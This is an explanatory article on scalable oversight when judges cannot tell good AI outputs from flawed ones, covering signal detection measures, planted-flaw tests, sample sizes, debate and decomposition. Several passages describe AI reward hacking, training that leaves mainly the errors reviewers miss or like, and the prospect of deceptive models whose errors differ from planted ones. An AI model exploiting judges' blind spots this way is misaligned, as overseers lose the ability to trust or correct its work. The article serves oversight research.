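# Overseeing AI when human judges do no better than chance

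## What it means for a judge to be at chance

Human oversight of AI means having people check an AI system's outputs and using their verdicts to train the system, test it, or decide whether to rely on its work. Sometimes a weaker AI model that people already trust does the checking instead. The person or model that gives the verdict is the judge, and oversight works only as far as the judge can tell a good output from a flawed one. A judge is *at chance* when its verdicts are statistically independent of whether the output is good or flawed, which makes them no more informative than coin flips.

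Developers lean on human verdicts because, for most of what people want from AI, nobody can write down a formula that scores it. People can still often recognise a good output when they see one, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces the whole practice to that asymmetry. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and developers train the main model to score well on those predictions. Human verdicts also underlie the classifiers that screen out harmful content, the benchmarks that rank models, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement", as Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put it in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. Yet most of the major RLHF papers do not even report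 how far their annotators agreed with one another, according to a review that *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites. (Agreement would not settle the matter anyway. Annotators who fall for the same trick agree perfectly.)

### Scalable oversight

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising ever more capable systems, though the term's meaning has changed somewhat. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term to mean the effective use of limited human oversight. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues used it to mean the supervision of systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. They want labels, reward signals or critiques that stay reliable after models reach roughly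 human level.

Hiring more competent reviewers helps when they are scarce, but hiring more reviewers who are at chance adds nothing. Oversight can then improve only if the reviewers do something different or the design uses different sources of information besides them.

Bowman and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which people answered hard multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable AI assistant. Together they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than the same people working unaided. That is encouraging, but the unaided participants were already well above chance, scoring about 50 to 57% on four-option questions where guessing gives 25%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol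 in production.

### Hits, false alarms and accuracy

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 reports and 100 of them contain a subtle flaw. The base rate, meaning the share of reports that are flawed before anyone checks them, is 10%. A judge reads each report and either flags it or accepts it.

Suppose 100 of an AI's 1,000 reports are flawed. A judge who accepts every report is 90% accurate but useless, because all 100 flawed reports get through. This 90% is the deference baseline, the accuracy anyone reaches by accepting whatever the AI says. A judge who flips a coin flags about 50 flawed reports and 450 sound ones, so the odds that a flagged report is flawed are 1 to 9, the same as for any report before judging. A judge at chance can also score well above 50%. One who flags one report in ten at random catches about 10 flawed reports, wrongly flags about 90 sound ones, and is about 82% accurate.

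Discrimination, the ability to give different verdicts to good and flawed outputs, is what matters in a judge, but accuracy also depends on the base rate and the judge's general leaning towards yes or no. Psychologists met the same problem in perception experiments. *Neural correlates of body and face perception* points out that percent correct reflects sensitivity only if the responder has no bias. Signal detection theory, the standard remedy, separates the hit rate, which is the share of flawed outputs that the judge flags, from the false-alarm rate, which is the share of good outputs that the judge flags. The two rates are equal for a judge at chance, whether both are 10% or both are 90%.

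A single number, d′ (pronounced d-prime), expresses the gap between them. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* gives the usual formulas:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means no discrimination. The criterion, c, measures the judge's leaning and is positive for a judge who tends to accept.

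If the judge gives each report a suspicion score instead of a yes or no, the natural measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen flawed report gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how language models tell AI-written text from human text, converts AUROC to d′ with d′ = √2 × z(AUROC). Neither measure depends on the base rate, because the hit rate is calculated only from flawed outputs and the false-alarm rate only from sound ones. The researchers also tested whether d′ is separate from a model's leaning toward one answer. They added a sentence to the prompt stating that 20, 50 or 80% of the texts came from an AI, which should change the model's leaning but not its d′.

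Real reviewers can tell flawed work from sound work and still score poorly on accuracy. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings so that they would know the right verdict in advance. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs, a d′ of about 1.1. The table shows how a judge with those rates would do on the 1,000 reports, alongside the other judges and one whom the flawed reports reliably fool.

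| Judge | Flawed reports flagged (of 100) | Sound reports flagged (of 900) | Accuracy | Odds that a flagged report is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | no flags |
| Flips a coin | 50 | 450 | 50% | 1 to 9 |
| Flags one in ten at random | 10 | 90 | 82% | 1 to 9 |
| Experts at the *EduPanel* rates | 44 | 90 | 85% | about 1 to 2 |
| Reliably fooled (30% hits, 70% false alarms) | 30 | 630 | 30% | 1 to 21 |

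The experts' flags would be very useful to anyone deciding which reports to reread, even though the experts have lower accuracy than the judge who never opens a report.

A strong leaning toward one answer can also hide excellent discrimination. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 identified every AI-generated portrait but also called 22.7% of the real photographs AI-generated. According to the paper, its balanced score of 88.6% was no better than that of a person in their twenties, although its d′ was well above theirs. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of the AI portraits, but that figure is misleading on its own because the model also flagged 68.2% of the real ones.

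### What one verdict is worth

*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) derives from Bayes' theorem the rule that a verdict multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. The last column of the table follows this rule. For a flag, the ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which at the *EduPanel* rates is 0.44 / 0.10 = 4.4. For any judge at chance, the ratio is 1, so a flag leaves the odds unchanged.

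Information theory puts the same point on an absolute scale. Take the balanced case, in which half the outputs are flawed and the judge is right with the same probability p on both kinds. One verdict then carries 1 − H(p) bits, where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the uncertainty that remains after the verdict. A full bit would settle the question. At p = 0.50 the verdict carries 0 bits, at 0.55 about 0.007, and at 0.70 about 0.12. The curve is very flat near the middle, so a judge who is right 55% of the time is a lot closer to a coin than the figure suggests: it takes about 16 such verdicts to match the information in one verdict at 70%, even if the judges' errors are independent. With the 1,000 reports the scale shrinks, because most reports are sound and there is less to find out. A perfect verdict would carry about 0.47 bits, and a verdict at the *EduPanel* rates carries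 about 0.05.

No later step can make a verdict worth 0 bits informative about whether a report is flawed. A judge at chance flags a flawed report exactly as often as a sound one. Any later step, such as weighting the flags, averaging them or feeding them to a larger model, therefore starts from the same mix of flags and acceptances in both cases and produces the same mix of results. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot increase what it reveals about its source.

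The inequality also applies one step earlier, to what the judge sees. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) discusses AI judges that have to check a claim about cost without seeing the source passage. If the source might give a price or not mention cost, and the judge can't tell which, it must give the same verdict in both cases and will be wrong in one. No later evaluator can recover the difference. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for stacks of judges, where each supervises the one below based on text passed upwards. The proof stops applying as soon as a later judge goes back to the original output or looks at fresh evidence, such as a record of what the model retrieved. This limit matters more for design than the theorem does.

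### Three ways of failing

"The judges can't tell" covers three situations, and they call for different designs.

Some judges are at chance on the whole output but better than chance on parts of it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of an AI that assures a conference organiser that a long schedule has no conflicts. The organiser may be unable to judge the whole schedule but can easily compare two entries. If the schedule must meet J requirements and the organiser checks one at random, a schedule with a conflict fails with probability at least 1/J, however persuasively the AI defends it. This check is weak, but its strength is known. Judges' performance also depends on how the designer asks the question. In *EduPanel* the experts revised 21% of ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so their revisions were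 close to chance. The same experts discriminated well when asked whether they agreed with the AI's output. But a hard task may not have easy parts. In an earlier experiment cited by Zhang and colleagues, each judge saw a single step of an argument, verdicts on the steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Other judges are at chance on the parts of an output as well as the whole. Someone checking a proof in a notation they never learned, for example, can't follow any single line of it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect that some future safety research by AI systems may rest on arguments that people cannot follow at all. Combining such a judge's answers cannot help, however it is done, so the information has to come from somewhere else. A test that uses only whole outputs cannot distinguish this judge from the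 conference organiser.

Judges can also do worse than chance, when a systematic error makes them prefer flawed outputs more often than good ones. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are disproportionately ones they miss or like. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements on safety-related tasks and found that committees of three people were right on 62.5% of questions overall, but on only 36.7% of those that Anthropic's model Sonnet got wrong. The lower figure is not necessarily below chance, because not every task offered exactly two answers and questions that a model gets wrong may simply be hard. But committees whose members saw candidate answers from Sonnet with short rationales were right on only 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, where human corrections mattered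 most.

In principle, a judge who is right 30% of the time provides as many bits of information as one who is right 70% of the time, because the information formula is symmetric. Aksu notes that swapping the verdicts of a judge below chance restores a useful check. For the reliably fooled judge in the table, the swapped verdicts flag 70 flawed reports and 270 sound ones, so the odds that a flagged report is flawed are about 1 to 4.

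Flipping the verdicts of a below-chance judge helps reliably only if someone knows the direction of the error and knows that it will hold. A negative d′ in a small sample may be just sampling error, as *Detrimental effects of atomoxetine on visual signal detection in rats* notes of its own measure. A real reversal may hold for only some kinds of case. Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time on financial reports and 30% of the time on medical ones. Over an even mixture, the judge is at chance, and flipping every verdict achieves nothing. Flipping only the medical verdicts raises accuracy to 70%, but someone must first find out that the medical reports are the ones the judge tends to get wrong.

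The direction of a judge's errors also changes as the AI improves. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to mark other models' answers, and found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. This is a shift in leniency rather than a reversal of d′, but a correction fitted on weaker models would similarly push verdicts the wrong way once the models became more accurate than the judge, which is the transition that scalable oversight is concerned with. If developers train a model on the flipped verdicts, it still learns to win a judge's approval, with the flipped judge replacing the original. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that selecting for a judge's approval can make the errors that the judge rewards more common, a problem known as reward hacking.

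### Where information can still come from

Even when a judge's verdict is worthless, the output is still readable. The flaw is still in the report, and an oversight design can include other ways to look for it.

It can ask the same judge easier questions, as with the conference schedule. Bowkis and colleagues think this is useful whenever each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true of the research tasks they worry about.

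An oversight design can also give an opponent an incentive to expose flaws. In a debate, two AI models argue opposing sides and each is rewarded for winning, so the model arguing against a flawed answer has a reason to look for the flaw and show it to the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes this as eliciting adversarial information that a judge would not have from looking at the answer alone. The judge must still be able to recognise the flaw when the model points it out.

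An overseer who cannot judge any single answer can still learn from how answers relate to each other. If a model gives two answers that cannot both be true, the overseer knows that at least one is false, even without knowing which. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) uses statistical relations instead. Agents who report truthfully on the same source produce reports that share information, and an overseer can estimate how much they share without knowing the truth. But agents who make the same mistake also produce reports that share information.

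Finally, some checks don't depend on the judge, such as running a program against tests or having software verify every step of a proof. People still have to decide whether the check tests the right thing. Zhang and colleagues mention that a formal proof can be correct but prove a slightly different theorem from the one its readers had in mind.

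## Measuring whether judges can tell good outputs from flawed ones

A planted-flaw test can show whether judges are at chance. The designer collects outputs that experts have checked, inserts an error into some of them, and asks judges for verdicts without telling them which outputs contain an error. Because the designer knows the right verdicts, calculating the hit rate and the false-alarm rate only takes counting. Building the test is harder, since a careless design can make judges at chance look competent and too few items can make competent judges appear to be guessing.

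### Building the test

Good and flawed outputs should differ only in the flaw. If the flawed outputs are also clumsier, judges can score well by noticing clumsiness, which won't help them catch a flawed output that reads well. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for AI judges built with particular care to avoid this problem. It contains 1,858 pairs of plans for machine-learning experiments. One plan in each pair describes an experiment from a published paper. The other is the same plan with one change that stops the experiment from supporting its conclusion, such as letting a method train on data meant for testing it. A typical plan is about 1,050 words long, and the typical change affects 2% of the text. AI models made the changes, and further AI checks removed pairs in which the change made no difference to the experiment or the wording gave it away.

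Someone also has to confirm that the planted flaws are real. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from their verdicts that 86% of the test's pairs are valid. When reviewers rejected a pair, they mostly thought the change altered the method without making the experiment clearly worse. Wrong labels lower a good judge's score towards chance, so a judge who was right on every valid pair and half of the others would score only 93%.

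Judges should see the outputs the way they would in real use. Choosing the better of two plans is easier than rating one plan alone, because the difference between the two shows the judge where to look. When Ebadian and colleagues had models score each plan separately, every model did worse, by 4 to 19 percentage points. If reviewers will normally read one report at a time, the test should work the same way, and no judge should see both versions of a report.

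Making half the outputs flawed gives the most information for a given number of judgments, but judges shouldn't know the proportion, because someone who knows that exactly ten of twenty reports are flawed can work out the last few by elimination. Irrelevant features, such as the position of the correct answer, should be balanced too. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked people two-option questions that an AI system had already answered. They made option A correct half the time, both among the questions the AI got right and among those it got wrong, so a habit of picking A could neither help nor hurt. If flaws are rare in the judges' normal work, they may accept outputs more readily there than in a test with an even split. A second round at the real base rate would show whether they do.

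The time limit matters as much as the materials. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) estimate that they would need months to fully review what their AI agents produced in a few weeks. A test that gives reviewers an afternoon per document would overstate how well they could review such a backlog. Long sessions can also make judges less accurate. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) had people rate news articles, and accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 articles but declined after about 30. Half the participants rated 12 articles or fewer, so the decline comes from an unusually persistent minority, but it is still a reason to keep sessions short.

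Judges should also say how confident they are. Confidence ratings can reveal weak discrimination that yes-or-no answers are too coarse to show, and they show which judges are confidently wrong. But people use rating scales differently. Loth and colleagues found one group who gave nearly everything low trust ratings and another who gave nearly everything high ones. Pooling their raw ratings would hide whatever discrimination they have, so it is safer to calculate AUROC for each judge and then average the results.

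A judge can also reject a flawed output for the wrong reason. To catch this, the test should require the judge to identify the flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets for this, with worked solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an artificial language. Experts marked the solutions as correct or flawed and, for most of the datasets, recorded where the error was or what was wrong. On graduate-level science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o was about as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. Requiring judges to identify the flaw also makes the test much harder to pass by luck, because a random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never finds the right mistake in a long document.

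The designer should also report results for each type of flaw. Ebadian and colleagues sorted theirs into eight types. About a fifth were confounded comparisons, in which something other than the thing being tested also changed, and 3% were data leaks, in which the method had data it should not have had. As with the earlier financial and medical reports, an overall score near 50% can hide some types that judges catch and others that reliably fool them. Planted flaws may also differ from the ones that matter. *FindTheFlaws* includes both errors that models made on their own and errors that models or experts inserted, but Recchia and colleagues warn that a deceptive model's errors might look different from all of these.

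### How many judgments a test needs

Suppose half the outputs are flawed and a judge with no leaning either way is right 55% of the time. The designer wants an 80% chance of detecting that the judge is better than a coin (this chance is the test's *power*) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the judge really is at chance. The number of independent judgments required is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 780

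The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and multiplies the standard deviation of a single verdict from a coin. The 0.84 comes from the 80% power and multiplies the same quantity for this judge. The 0.05 in the denominator is the difference the designer hopes to detect. Because the formula squares it, halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of verdicts needed.

| True accuracy | Judgments needed to tell it from 50% |
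|---|---|
| 70% | about 50 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |

With 100 judgments, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a judge who got 55 right might really be right anywhere from 45% to 65% of the time. If the true figure is 55%, a study of this size will fail to find a significant difference from chance about five times in six. A small study that finds judges "no better than chance" is therefore weak evidence that they can't tell good outputs from flawed ones.

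*Original editions* (2026), Lancaster University's set of public quizzes on recognising AI-generated content, included a singing quiz in which people were right about 54.6% of the time. Over 7,947 judgments, that is clearly above chance, but a study with 100 judgments would usually have been too small to detect the difference. Anyone could take the quizzes, as often as they liked, so even with a large sample, the percentages describe only the people who chose to play.

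A study can show that any ability judges have to tell good outputs from flawed ones is too small to be useful, but it can't prove that they are exactly at chance. This requires deciding beforehand how small is too small and collecting enough judgments, about 2,400 for a margin of error of 2 percentage points either way. The threshold depends on the oversight scheme. A reviewer who is right 52% of the time is nearly worthless alone, but a scheme that pools hundreds of independent reviewers might be able to use that accuracy.

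All these numbers assume independent judgments, but in practice judgments come in clusters. Suppose 16 people judge 50 reports each, for a total of 800 judgments. If the correlation between two verdicts by the same person is only 0.05, the usual correction divides the sample by 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, which leaves the equivalent of about 230 independent judgments. The effective sample also shrinks when many people judge the same few reports. In the main experiment in Recchia and colleagues' *Confirmation Bias*, the questions varied in difficulty (standard deviation 0.85 on a log-odds scale) far more than the participants varied in ability (0.29). With variation like that, a designer learns more from adding questions than from adding people.

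### Judges who have seen the AI's answer

In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues described earlier, people chatting with an unreliable assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and suggest that at least part of this gain arose because people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said. That would make the gain weaker evidence that people can catch an AI's mistakes by questioning it. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had taken fewer turns in the conversation (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who got it wrong), and accuracy was highest among those who had asked nothing.

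People who use their own knowledge where they have it and the model's answer elsewhere can outscore both the model and themselves working alone, without anyone detecting an error. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of two-option questions and guesses the rest, which gives 65% alone, and the model is right 75% of the time, whether or not the person knows the answer. With this strategy the person scores 82.5%, but accepts every mistake the model makes on questions they can't answer. As models improve, there are fewer questions on which the person knows something the model doesn't, and the advantage disappears.

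The transcripts do not prove that people worked this way. Hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, which would produce the same pattern. The pattern also did not appear on the other task, in which participants answered questions about long stories they had only five minutes to look at. Recchia and colleagues think the strategy would have helped little there, since people could rarely know the answer themselves. So the reanalysis does not explain the gain on that task.

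The extended version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of a preliminary experiment using questions on which participants were expected to have little outside knowledge. Each of 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. Before getting any help, participants were right 55% of the time, which was significantly above chance, though 768 answers were only just enough to show it. They then questioned a GPT-3.5 model that got 75% of the questions right on its own. People who only chatted with the model reached 69%, significantly worse than the model alone. Others first read a short AI-written argument for each of the two answers (the paper calls this a one-turn debate) and reached 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's 75%.

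These participants did better than chance at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. On the 192 occasions when the model's own answer was wrong, they got the question right 72 times, or 37.5%. Together with their overall accuracy of 71%, this implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. They still did worse than the deference baseline because the model's right answers outnumbered its wrong ones three to one. For every 100 questions, they corrected about 9 wrong answers and rejected about 13 right ones. The corrections were also partly due to the model, which in 20 of the 72 cases had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In most of the others, participants had got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together by asking in several ways.

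Recchia and colleagues found that one-turn debates helped people when the model was wrong, which is when they most needed help. In those cases, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than people who had not. This finding came from an exploratory analysis rather than a planned test, so it needs to be replicated.

For the main experiment, the researchers wanted people who would put in more effort, so they hired 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 two-option questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. Participants gave a probability for each answer, then read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4 with its reasoning, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They gave a second probability, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI, and gave a third. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which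 GPT-4 had written to help them check that answer.

GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, so anyone who accepted every answer would score 75%. Participants with the research list scored 73% and those without it 74%. Scores varied little between people, so any benefit from the list on these questions was probably a point or so at most. The lists weren't very good. On the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the listed points would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

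Worryingly, participants gave the AI's answer a higher probability after 20 minutes of research intended to check it, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as confirmation. That would be reasonable if their research would usually have turned up a contradiction when the AI was wrong, but a non-expert may not recognise one on questions about surgery and evidence law. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. Even so, participants moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong. Across the whole procedure, the odds they gave to the AI's answer grew by a factor about twice as large when it was right.

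The experiments used non-expert judges, older models and very simple forms of help, and did not include multi-turn debate. They still show why a test should compare judges with the deference baseline as well as with chance.

### Finding the error itself

Medical journals have tested how well reviewers detect flaws by planting errors in papers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) received three published papers on clinical trials, each altered to contain nine major errors. They found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or between 29% and 33%. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* reports that training made little difference. Reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a faulty method of assigning patients to treatments.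 More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper noticed this error, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it.

These reviewers missed most of the errors, but they did far better than chance, since hardly anyone names a specific flaw in a clinical trial by luck. It is harder to tell how well they could distinguish flawed papers from sound ones, because every paper they read contained planted errors and the trial therefore gives no false-alarm rate. A reviewer who complains about randomisation in every paper would get credit for noticing a flaw here. Counting reported errors can also make reviewers look worse than they are. A reviewer who took part in a similar BMJ test with eight errors later wrote to Times Higher Education that they had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look for more flaws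 if the editors wanted. If a test scores reviewers on how many errors they report, they should be asked to list every error they find.

Specialists do not necessarily do much better. On a set of deliberately difficult medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, a clinician correctly described the error in 34% of the flawed solutions, and the best AI model in 80%. Recchia and colleagues note that a group of clinicians might have done better than one. Both people and models had most trouble with arguments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, a flaw that an overseer who checks only verdicts would miss. On arguments with the correct verdict on a computer program but the wrong account of its faults, the best model explained the mistake 40% of the time and human programmers 26%. The experts often disagreed with one another on these, so the answer key may be partly responsible for the low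 scores.

When Redwood Research had people and AI models audit research code in 2026, some of it deliberately altered, neither group caught the alterations reliably.

AI models are the most likely judges for work that people have no time to read, and *Tampered ML* tests them on the kind of judgement that automated research would require. A model sees a sound plan and a flawed version of it, and chooses the sounder one. It then chooses again with the order reversed, and gets credit only if it is correct both times, so random guessing scores 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. The pairs are harder than average, because Ebadian and colleagues removed those that a panel of models had found easy. However, a real plan might have several flaws or none, and it doesn't come with a sound version for comparison. When Opus 5 scored plans one at a time, it ranked the sound version higher in only 68.8% of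 pairs, where chance is 50%.

Showing each pair of plans in both orders was essential. The older Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single presentations, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. A model that always chose the first plan would score 50% on single presentations, the same as random guessing, and 0% on pairs. Such a model would only be ignoring the content, but its 0% could be mistaken for evidence that it was reliably fooled. When models got a pair right in just one order, their explanations had usually identified the planted flaw. They then reasoned themselves into dismissing it when the order was reversed.

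The models' explanations for their wrong choices fit this reading, since they often mentioned the relevant issue and then excused it because the flawed plan was more specific, disclosed the problem openly or followed common practice. Ebadian and colleagues also gave the models hints on the harder pairs. Scores rose when they told the models that one plan contained a flaw, and rose further when they also named the type of flaw. Real overseers can't honestly give such hints, because nobody knows in advance whether there is a flaw. But the hints are very useful for diagnosing why a judge fails. A judge who improves after a hint has the necessary knowledge and is failing to apply it, while one who stays at chance probably lacks that knowledge.

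### Recognising who wrote something

Many of the best-known results at or near chance come from experiments in which people try to tell AI-written text from human text. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, reported that people were close to chance at telling the model's short news articles from real ones. Later results vary. In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 214 people on 500 texts, half of them written by AI, across ten genres, and found an accuracy of about 59%. In the Lancaster University quizzes, people averaged 64.8% on hotel reviews and 69.8% on short recordings of speech.

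These experiments are poor evidence about oversight because recognising who wrote something is a different ability from recognising whether it is right. Both AIs and people can write true or false articles. People judging authorship look for traces of the writer, such as rhythm, blandness or a suspicious lack of detail, whereas judging correctness requires comparing the text with the world, or one part of the argument with another. In oversight, the judge usually knows that an AI wrote the output, so even perfect skill at detecting authorship would not help.

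The two abilities also change differently as models improve. The GPT-3 paper points out that developers train language models to match the distribution of human writing, so people should find authorship harder to detect as that training succeeds. But imitating human prose does not make the content correct. The two abilities overlap somewhat, since the same paper notes that factual mistakes could reveal that GPT-3 wrote an article. That clue becomes less useful as models make fewer obvious mistakes.

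Loth and colleagues had participants use separate sliders to rate whether a person or a machine had written an article and whether it was genuine or fake. Across 2,318 judgments, the authorship ratings for human and AI articles did not differ significantly, and the researchers conclude that people cannot tell them apart. But about 98% of the articles were by AI. If the judgments followed the same split, only about 46 concerned human writing, too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference.

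*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of near-chance performance. In the study, 786 people worked on group tasks by text chat without being told that some of their teammates were AI agents. Asked afterwards whether each teammate was a person or an AI, they labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human teammates as AI, giving a d′ of 0.117 (95% confidence interval −0.007 to 0.257). Even at the top of that interval, a judge with no bias toward either answer would be right only 55% of the time, which suggests that any ability to tell the two apart was small. Yan and colleagues also argue that the average did not conceal a skilled minority, but each person judged only two teammates, far too few to measure individual skill.

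The same participants did distinguish slightly between AI and human teammates when they rated how human each one seemed on a seven-point scale. They gave AI teammates an average of 5.10 and human teammates 5.40, a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. This difference was tiny but statistically significant, while the difference in the direct verdicts was not. The conversations contained much more information than the ratings reflected, since software using features of the same conversations told the AI agents from the people very accurately. Participants relied on how quickly a teammate replied, how fluent the messages were and how scripted they seemed, none of which had much to do with whether the teammate was human.

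## Breaking a judgement into parts people can check

Decomposition replaces a question that judges answer no better than chance with smaller questions they can answer, like the conference organiser's comparison of two entries. Before relying on it, a designer should test whether judges catch planted flaws in the parts as well as in whole outputs.

### The four steps

Suppose an AI writes a research report concluding that a drug shortens hospital stays. A reviewer with one afternoon may well do no better than chance at judging whether the conclusion is sound. The designer first splits this question. The conclusion holds only if the data are as described, the code works as described, the statistics suit the data, and the final inference follows from the results. The designer can split each of these again until only leaf questions remain, small enough for a judge to answer directly. A leaf question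 about the data might be whether the patient numbers match the hospital's records, and one about the code might be whether the script silently drops patients who died.

Judges then answer the leaf questions. Different people can take different ones, so the statistician need not read the code.

The third step is to combine the answers. For this report, a serious flaw in any part invalidates the conclusion. Averaging the answers would be a mistake, because a report with invented data but faultless code, statistics and reasoning would score three out of four. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same weakness in the checklists developers use to score a model's answers during training. If the score is a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easier ones.

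Finally, someone has to check the split itself by asking whether a flawed report could pass every leaf. Suppose the hospital data include several stays by the same patient, but the statistical test assumes that every record comes from a different person. One reviewer correctly finds that the data are accurate, and another correctly finds that the test is a standard choice, but the result is still invalid. Another leaf question, about whether the data meet the test's assumptions, would catch the error, but someone has to think of it. Outside raters can help, as in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), where people rated AI-generated splits of factual claims for completeness and four other qualities without knowing which method had produced which split. A designer can also plant flaws in whole reports, choosing them without regard to the split, and count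 how many would get through even if the judges answered every leaf question correctly.

### What the early designs asked of people

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a way to train a model on questions too hard for any person to answer or judge. A person breaks a hard question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. To choose between two designs for a city's transit system, for example, the person might ask which is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong, then weigh the replies. Developers train the model to produce the combined answer directly, then repeat the process with the improved model. The person never has to judge a finished answer. The method works only if the person and several copies of the model do better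 together than one copy alone, though a small improvement is enough.

Christiano and colleagues tested this on five artificial problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points. A short program they wrote took the person's place. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments did not test whether people can split up real problems.

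*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which a person still judges the output but gets help from AI assistants that people have already trained on narrower tasks. Someone judging a novel might receive a plot summary, a grammar check and an account of how the characters develop. The judge has to decide which aspects to hand over, and the list must be complete, because training can worsen any aspect that nobody assesses. The paper suggests having one model propose the list and another point out what is missing. It leaves open whether the assistants' mistakes would grow or shrink from one round of training to the next.

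Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI then tried decomposition with real people and a real task. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A fixed procedure cut each book into passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the book. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts, looking only at the text the model had been given for that step. Someone comparing two summaries of a whole book saw the summaries they were based on, but not the book. Having people read the books would have cost over 50 times as much for each piece of training data.

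Wu and colleagues had people read 40 popular new books in full and rate summaries of them. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, as did some human-written ones, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than the human-written ones. Summaries of whole books also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, which the researchers put down to errors building up. This is good evidence that decomposition saves time, but weaker evidence about judges who do no better than chance, because these people could judge a summary well once they had read the book.

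Splitting judgements into parts is now routine in automated fact-checking and in checklists for scoring answers. The larger hope, that it would let people supervise research they cannot judge as a whole, is still unproven. In 2026, Bowkis and colleagues considered it unclear whether iterated amplification or recursive reward modelling would work for the hardest parts of safety research.

### How errors add up

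Suppose a judgement has k leaves, all k verdicts must be right, and each is wrong with probability e. If the errors are independent, the whole is right with probability

(1 − e)^k

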